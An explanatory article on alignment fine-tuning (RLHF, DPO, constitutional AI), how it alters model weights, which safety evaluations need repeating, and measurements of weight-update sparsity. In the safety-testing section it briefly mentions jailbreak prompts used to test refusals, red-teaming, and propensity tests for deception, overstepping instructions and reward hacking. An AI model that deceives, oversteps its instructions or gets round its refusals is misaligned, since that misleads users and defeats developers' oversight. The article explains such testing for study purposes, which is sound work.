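# How alignment fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and which safety tests must be repeated afterwards

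## What alignment training and safety testing are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training software sets by working through examples. Alignment fine-tuning is a late part of that training. The developer further adjusts the weights of a model that already writes fluently, so that it follows instructions, turns down some requests and generally behaves as the developer intends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the goal of this stage for Claude Opus 4.7 as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

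Safety testing is an attempt to find out whether a model could do serious harm, whether it tends to, and whether its protections hold when people attack them. It is hard to separate from alignment training because each round of training changes the model that the tests measured.

### Weights, layers and checkpoints

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. The model receives text as tokens, which are usually smaller than a word, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) says the vectors inside a model typically contain between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers. Each layer changes these vectors, mostly by multiplying them with matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights.

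The attention part of a layer moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and the vectors at that position and earlier ones by two more matrices to get "keys" and "values". The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the current position. In "Ask the nurse whether she is free", this is how the position of "she" can pick up information about "nurse". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In its simplest form, one matrix gives the vector more entries, a fixed function shrinks some of them, and a second matrix restores the original number of entries. Normalisation steps, which contain very few weights, rescale the vectors to keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every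 token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities, draws the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Training changes the weights through a very large number of small gradient steps. In each step the software runs a batch of text through the model and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. During pretraining, the loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The loss there is about 1.61. The software then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These sensitivities together form the gradient, and each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

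$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If the step raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.25, the loss on that token falls to about 1.39. (Optimisers used in practice also use earlier gradients, but the idea is the same.) The step is calculated only to reduce the loss on that batch, but the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so other behaviour can change too.

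A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Two checkpoints from the same training run have the same layers and matrices and share much of their training history, but they can answer the same prompt differently, so careful researchers record exactly which one they tested. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, identified each open model by a specific uploaded version and recorded a dated snapshot for every query to a commercial model. When a provider withdrew a snapshot halfway through, the researchers tested both the old and new snapshots and reported the results separately.

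### From pretraining to release

First, pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text but has had little or no training in how to behave as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Next, the developer trains it on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Finally, the developer releases the model as part of a product that includes filters and other software.

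The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a good example because the institute publishes the checkpoint from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for the reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining, including two shorter phases on selected data and long documents, took about 47 days on a cluster that ended up with 1,024 specialised chips. The later stages took about nine days. For SFT, the team trained four candidates with different learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent roughly 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. A single stage therefore yields several checkpoints, most of which users never see. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

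The later stages can take a tiny share of the training computation. *mSFT* (2026) puts all post-training (everything after the base model) at between 0.32% and 0.52% of the total for OLMo 2, the previous generation. That share is not directly comparable with Olmo 3's nine days out of 56, which measure time rather than computation and include repeated runs, evaluation and time lost to unstable hardware.

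Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of alignment training, normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is used at the same stage of training and also starts from judgements about which of two answers is better, but it adjusts the weights directly from those judgements, without a separate reward model.

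Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, covers both stages. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the developer uses the rewrites for SFT. In the second, a model does much of the judging that people do in RLHF. It picks the answer that better fits the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

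Many pipelines add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the reward model with a fixed set of rules that mark each answer right or wrong. This stage is usually used to improve mathematics and code rather than conduct, but it still changes the model's weights, so anyone who tested the model's conduct beforehand has to take this stage into account.

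The training stages have no standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a last alignment stage. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the chat version of Olmo 3 starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, not from the base model. "The model before alignment" can therefore refer to several different checkpoints, and a comparison is unclear unless its starting checkpoint is specified.

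Accounts also differ on how much of the model such training can change. Krishnamurthy's review describes RLHF as updating a restricted set of weights while the rest stay frozen or tightly constrained. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, note that developers widely use full fine-tuning, which allows every weight to change. Both methods are in use, but for large released models it is safer to assume full fine-tuning unless the developer reports otherwise.

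Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They also keep updating models after release, often with more fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of safety test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. They may give it tools, tune the prompts or train it further, because a determined criminal might do the same. Testers often can't safely test the dangerous act itself, so they use a stand-in. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Testers can't let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen.

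A propensity evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to, rather than whether it can. The misbehaviour might be flattery, deception or overstepping its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the company describes the model and its tests, reports one such evaluation. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged for serious misalignment.

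Propensities are hard to score. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more capability generally means more success, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model can be dangerous because it never refuses or useless because it refuses everything. A bad tendency can also be hard to tell from a lack of skill, so they make the task very easy. In one of their examples, the model is told to get more money and chooses between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. A model that can compare two numbers and still picks red has shown a preference for red.

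A safeguard evaluation checks whether refusals, filters and monitors hold when users try to defeat them. For its static jailbreak test, a simple example, OpenAI collected a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) on biology, violence and hacking, then recorded the share that the model refused. Half came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so the tested model cannot score well only by having trained against that attacker. OpenAI ran the test without its product filters, so it measured only the protection that training had put into the weights, which is the part that further training can alter.

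One task can serve more than one of these purposes. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign on its own. A helpful-only version, which was not trained to refuse, fell well short of the skill required, which is a result about capability. The fully trained version refused, which is a result about behavior. Later training could undermine either result without affecting the other, by making the model more skilled or by weakening its refusals.

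None of the three kinds of test can prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Which results still hold

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. Alignment training produces a new checkpoint, so someone has to decide which old results still apply to the model that people will use.

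OpenAI had to decide whether to repeat safety tests on o1, its 2024 reasoning model. The *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card lists evaluations on a near-final checkpoint and on the version released on 5 December. Between the near-final checkpoint and the later releases, OpenAI did more post-training, which it described as incremental, to improve how the model followed formats and instructions. The base model was unchanged, and OpenAI judged that its earlier frontier testing still applied. That may well have been right, but it was a judgement about how much a small amount of training can change a model, and readers cannot check it from the card's description alone.

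The simplest approach is to repeat every test on every new checkpoint, which is practical for some tests. An automated question set, for example, is a script that sends the same prompts to the new model, scores the replies and produces a number to compare with the old one. Ettinger and colleagues report that evaluating checkpoints took up a larger proportion of computing resources during post-training, partly because reasoning models write such long answers. Even so, question sets mostly require machine time, and a team can run many at once.

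Expert red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for weaknesses, is harder to repeat because it needs specialists, and what they find depends on who they are and how long they have. OpenAI reuses part of this work by running the jailbreaks from earlier rounds against each new model as an automated regression test, which shows whether earlier weaknesses have returned. The test cannot find attacks that nobody has tried yet, so OpenAI also ran new rounds of red-teaming on Astra.

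Human studies are probably the slowest tests. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual design in biology. One group gets access to the model and a control group gets only web search. Both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen, and the difference between their results estimates how much the model helps. Researchers have to recruit and supervise the participants, and they need new ones for the next checkpoint because the previous ones have practised the task. A developer can easily produce several new checkpoints before such a study is finished.

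According to Google DeepMind's paper, developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they currently leave a safety buffer. They test at intervals, measured in months or in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods), and set the pass mark low enough that a model should not reach a dangerous threshold before the next test. This approach suits capabilities that grow with scale better than it suits alignment training. Post-training on the scale of OLMo 2's adds so little computation that it might barely count towards the next test if the interval is measured in effective compute. The buffer is also meant to allow for growing capabilities, not for changes in what the model refuses.

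## How RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI each change the weights

RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI all update the weights with the gradient step described earlier, but they differ in how they compute the loss and where the training answers come from. These differences determine the direction in which the weights move, while the distance depends largely on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

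Papers on these methods call the language model a policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it is usually tiny. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. The formulas therefore use its logarithm, which here is about −36.

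### RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which has the same architecture and differs only in its fine-tuning. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss is

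$$L_R = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, it predicts the person's choice with a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Up to this point the language model's own weights haven't moved.

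The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward for the model's own answers to the training prompts $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In practice the software deducts $\beta(\ln \pi_\theta - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 2.0, and its log-probability is −40 under the current model and −55 under the reference model. The deduction is 0.75 when $\beta = 0.05$, more than a third of the reward, but only 0.015 when $\beta = 0.001$.

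Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reward model gives one score at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. The second round of RLHF in that paper used the model from the first round as the new reference, so a small KL divergence in the second round doesn't mean that the model is still close to the original SFT model.

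The software can't differentiate the reward directly, because the model picks its tokens by random draws. It estimates the gradient from sampled answers instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the common estimator, called the policy gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the model generated, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. A second network, called the critic or value function, usually predicts the expected result. If a polite refusal receives a reward of 2.0 and the critic predicted 1.2, the advantage is roughly 0.8, and the step makes the tokens of that refusal more likely after that prompt. A reward of 0.4 would make them less likely. The gradient runs back through the whole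 network, so it can change any weight the developer has left trainable.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, limits how much the model's probabilities change in a single update. It compares each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote the batch, and calls the ratio $\rho_t$. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the objective as

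$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, training raises the probability until it reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token adds nothing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.24. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token still contributes to the gradient when its probability has moved the wrong way, for example when a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.20. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

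PPO's clip resets with each new batch, so a token that becomes 20% more likely in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely as it was. Only the KL penalty ties the model to its starting point. Both the clip and the penalty act on output probabilities for the training prompts and don't directly limit the weights, so the model's behaviour on very different prompts can change without increasing the penalty.

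Some developers further restrain the updates by also training the model to stay good at predicting text from an earlier stage of training. InstructGPT's main version mixed pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage, and *Safe RLHF* adds a similar term computed on its SFT data.

### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, but the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues begin with a known result. For any reward, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

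$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and increases those of answers with high rewards. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2. The better answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 1.5 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$.

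The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. Write $\Delta_w$ for the preferred answer's log-ratio, $\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ for the rejected answer's. The reward model's loss then turns into a loss on the language model:

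$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO only has to compute how likely each of the two answers is under the model in training and under the frozen reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the KL constraint implicit because it enters through the reference model, with no separate penalty to set.

The gradient shows what happens to the weights:

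$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)}_{\text{factor for this pair}}\big(\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient moves the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor sets how strongly each pair pulls. (Anyone checking the formulas should watch for two slips. The appendix of the DPO paper reverses the sign inside $\sigma$, and Krishnamurthy divides by $\beta$ in the formula for the reward where he should multiply.)

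Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At the first step the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair's gradient has a factor of $0.1 \times \sigma(0) = 0.05$. Suppose training later raises the log-probability of one preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10. The gap between the log-ratios is then 20, and the factor falls to $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.1 \times 20)$, or about 0.012. This is about a quarter of its starting value, so pairs the model still gets wrong account for more of the update.

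| Gap between the log-ratios | Factor at $\beta = 0.1$ | Pull compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (model favours the rejected answer) | 0.088 | 1.8 times |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.04 |

If both answers have 100 tokens, a gap of 20 requires a change of only about 10% in the probability of a typical token. With a larger $\beta$, the pull fades at a smaller gap. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising forum posts, the factor starts at 0.25 and is almost zero when the gap reaches 20.

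The relative size of the factor across pairs matters more than the raw value of 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant would therefore hardly change the steps, but a pair with a quarter of another pair's factor still has a quarter of its influence.

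Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that raised the log-probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones, without the factor that weakens these changes. On the summarising task, the resulting model produced little except the word "when", over and over. A log-probability can fall without limit, so making a rejected answer less likely always reduces the simpler loss, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's language.

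DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the changes in their log-probabilities. A gap of 20 can mean that the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25. The model has then shifted probability to answers that nobody compared, so a falling DPO loss is weak evidence about what the model will write.

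### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, in its original form, uses the losses already described. What it changes is who writes the example answers and who judges them.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful about its answer, then to rewrite it. The new answer called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, using one of 16 written principles, picked at random, for each revision.

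Constitutional AI used the revised answers for SFT, along with ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts. SFT started from a pretrained base model, so the model learned from answers that a related model had written. Training made one pass through the data, with 1,024 sequences in each batch and a learning rate half that of pretraining. There were about a million answers, so training took roughly 980 steps if each answer was one sequence. The loss is the usual $-\ln p$ on each token. It raises the probability of the revised answer, but unlike DPO it has no term that directly lowers the probability of the harmful original.

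In the second stage, the SFT model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model read both answers and one of the principles, then chose (A) or (B). The researchers used its probabilities for the two letters as the label, so a label could be split 70/30. They combined these labels with human judgements about helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and ran reinforcement learning against it as in RLHF.

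The labels also affect how strongly reinforcement learning changes the model. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the final model learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The reward model's loss helps explain why. With a 60/40 label, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With a 100/0 label, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so the reward model can learn much larger differences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model toward the higher scores.

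The reinforcement learning settings came from an earlier Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used PPO with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1. On that reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the improvement took about four times the divergence. This pattern is expected while changes to the output probabilities are small, because the reward then grows in proportion to the change and the divergence grows with its square.

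Anthropic has since replaced its list of separate principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, dates the document to 21 January 2026. Anthropic uses this constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training data, including documents that help a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might apply, suitable answers, and rankings of possible answers. The announcement gives no learning rates, step counts or measurements of the weights.

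The effect of constitutional AI on the weights therefore has to be inferred from its stages. In the 2022 version, the SFT stage probably changed them a lot, because it started from a base model and used half the pretraining learning rate, which is high for fine-tuning. The earlier Anthropic project fine-tuned its reward models on human comparisons at one hundredth of the pretraining rate. The reinforcement learning stage started from a model that already behaved roughly as intended, which suggests smaller changes, but about 1.28 million prompts were available, and many small updates can add up. The effect of the current version is even less certain because Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the losses. The documents and sample answers would suit the ordinary next-token loss, and the rankings would suit a reward model or DPO.

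### What decides the size of the update

The learning rate and the number of steps together set a rough limit on how far a weight can move. Most current runs use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients so that one step rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) lists settings for both SFT and PPO. Its SFT run took 1,024 steps at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with a schedule that roughly halved the average rate, so a weight could move by about 0.005 if every step pushed it the same way. Its PPO run made about 420 updates at $10^{-6}$, which gives a limit of about 0.0004 if each update was a single optimiser step. Real movements are smaller because successive steps partly cancel. The limit for SFT is about 12 times as high, mostly because of its higher learning rate.

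Other research runs use similar learning rates for reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) used $10^{-6}$ for PPO and for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt and so needs no critic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

| Run | Method | Learning rate | KL coefficient, or $\beta$ for DPO |
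|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | SFT | $10^{-5}$ | none |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 |
| *Echo Chamber* | PPO and GRPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 (also tried 0 and 0.01) |
| *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* | PPO | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.05 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 (0.5 for summarising) |

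These are research experiments, and a company preparing a model for release may choose quite different settings.

The number of steps varies more. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) usually ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps and generally found no benefit in going up to 400. Training a reasoning model can take far more steps. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for reproducing the DeepSeek-R1 experiments on a small model that assumes 8,000 steps. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that many steps would raise the ceiling to 0.008, above that of the SFT run. A small learning rate is therefore not enough to conclude that a particular reinforcement learning run changed the weights only slightly.

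Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty matters. *A Long Way to Go* reports that the KL coefficient and the batch size were the most important settings for stable training. It used a coefficient of 0.04, which is 40 times the one Anthropic used and thought might have no effect. Both can be right, because a penalty can only matter if it is large compared with the rewards, and different reward models have different scales. Coefficients from different projects therefore can't be compared directly. Some training code omits the penalty altogether. According to Krishnamurthy, the optional reinforcement learning stage of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project, has neither a KL penalty nor clipping.

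Zhu and colleagues show that, in theory, halving $\beta$ exactly squares the ratio between the best model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. But this describes the outputs of a perfectly trained model, and only loosely predicts how the weights change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that DPO barely changed the direction of the vectors that the MLPs write (a cosine similarity of 0.99 in four models), and thought the KL constraint was the likely reason. A low learning rate could have the same effect.

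The source of the training text probably matters as well. For the next-token loss, the push on the score of the correct token is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A token at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a token at 0.05 gets 0.95. On-policy data consists mostly of tokens that the model already finds likely, so it tends to produce weaker pushes than text from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning the advantage multiplies the same quantity. The optimiser's rescaling blurs this effect, so it is a reason to expect smaller updates, not a guarantee. (Researchers have also tested whether on-policy data explains why many weights end up unchanged, which is a question for the next section.)

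PPO trains on-policy, on new answers the model writes throughout training. DPO normally uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Developers often reuse public datasets written by other models, although Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. If the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, they suggest first training the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the two models. Even pairs that start on-policy gradually become less so as training changes the model.

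Finally, the developer decides which weights can change. An alternative to full fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they contain few numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights. LoRA with an inner dimension, or rank, of 16 adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% as many. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. *A Long Way to Go* used LoRA for its PPO runs, mainly to fit all the models it needed into memory.

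When the developer merges LoRA's addition, $BA$, into the original weights, nearly every entry in the matrix can change, not just 0.8% of them, because $BA$ is the same size as the matrix and nearly all its entries can be nonzero. LoRA does restrict the pattern of the change, because every row of $BA$ is a mixture of the same 16 rows of $A$. Matrices without an addition stay unchanged.

Restricting which weights are trained doesn't necessarily restrict how much a model's behaviour changes. Zhu and colleagues froze every original layer of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted a copy of the bottom layer, and trained only that copy with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline, the model won 20.5% of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 20.2% after full DPO training and 3.1% for the SFT model that both started from. Full training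 did somewhat better on two other benchmarks, but the two methods produced gains of similar size.

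## Comparing two checkpoints to see how many weights changed

The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far a weight can move. Subtracting the checkpoint before a training stage from the one after it shows how far each weight actually moved. Outsiders can do this only with open models, which supply all the measurements below.

### Making the comparison

The result depends on which two checkpoints are compared. For example, the Allen Institute for AI built its open model Tulu 3 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1, first with SFT and then with DPO. To isolate the effect of DPO, we have to compare the DPO checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint, because a comparison with the Llama base model would combine the effects of both stages. Both checkpoints should also use the same number format, usually bf16, because converting one to a coarser format slightly changes many of its weights.

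The software then subtracts the checkpoints one matrix at a time, giving an update $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$ for each matrix, and counts the entries that changed. Update sparsity is the share that didn't:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

If 1.5 billion of a model's 8 billion weights changed, the update sparsity is about 81%. (Only the update is sparse. The trained model has as many nonzero weights as before.)

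Counting changed weights requires a rule for when a weight is unchanged. The strictest rule is that the two stored numbers must be identical. Mukherjee and colleagues instead treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, to allow for limited precision. The choice of rule can shift the percentage of weights counted as changed by more than 25 points.

Counts for each matrix and layer are useful alongside the total, because the total can hide a matrix that training left unchanged. Counts also don't measure how much the weights changed. A common measure of this is the Frobenius norm of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by the Frobenius norm of the original matrix. Suppose the weights in a matrix are all about 0.02. If 20% of them move by 0.00012, the relative size of the update is about 0.3%. If only 1% of them move, but by 0.01, it is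 5%. The second update changes far fewer weights but is more than 18 times as large.

The rank of an update, the number of independent directions it contains, has little to do with its sparsity. If training changed only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 0.02% of the weights would change, but the update would have the highest possible rank, 4,096, because each row's change would be independent of the others. A merged LoRA update has a low rank but changes nearly every weight in the matrix.

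### Most weights stay the same after preference training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published checkpoints of ten fully fine-tuned models, trained with seven algorithms that included PPO, GRPO, DPO and several relatives of DPO. In the main results, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version, though more than 3 billion weights still changed in the larger model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. SFT changed far more weights, leaving only 6% to 15% the same in three pairs of base and SFT models.

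(The paper contains some inconsistencies. An appendix lists another model at 53.2%, well below the stated minimum, and gives Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO 76.4% where the main table has 86.5%. For Zephyr, a model discussed below, the text has 6.8% and the table 7.7%. None of these affects the contrast with SFT.)

The changes were spread across the layers. Nearly all matrices had similar sparsity, except the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning also left most of the token embeddings and the final output matrix unchanged, while SFT changed the output matrix substantially. An even spread of changes doesn't mean that every layer matters equally for behaviour.

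The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it, so full fine-tuning did not produce anything like a LoRA update. The high rank is not very surprising, because if a fifth of the entries in a large matrix change without a strict pattern, the update will almost certainly have full rank. Rank also counts a very faint direction the same as a strong one.

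Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used measures that take strength into account. (These are not the Zhu and colleagues who trained an inserted copy of a Llama layer.) They compared each matrix's strongest directions before and after training, along with its singular values, which measure how strong each direction is. Reinforcement learning hardly rotated the strongest directions and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT changed both noticeably more. Both also changed little in one model trained with DPO and one trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

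### How bf16 rounding affects the count

A bf16 number has seven fraction bits, so there are 128 values between one power of two and the next, and the gap between values doubles at each power of two. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts on one of these values has to move about 0.00006, half the gap, before it rounds to the next one. With steps of 0.000003, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

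| Size of the weight | Gap between bf16 values | Steps of 0.000003 before a change shows | Can a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 detect a change of one gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 | No |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 2 | No |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 81 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 651 | Yes |

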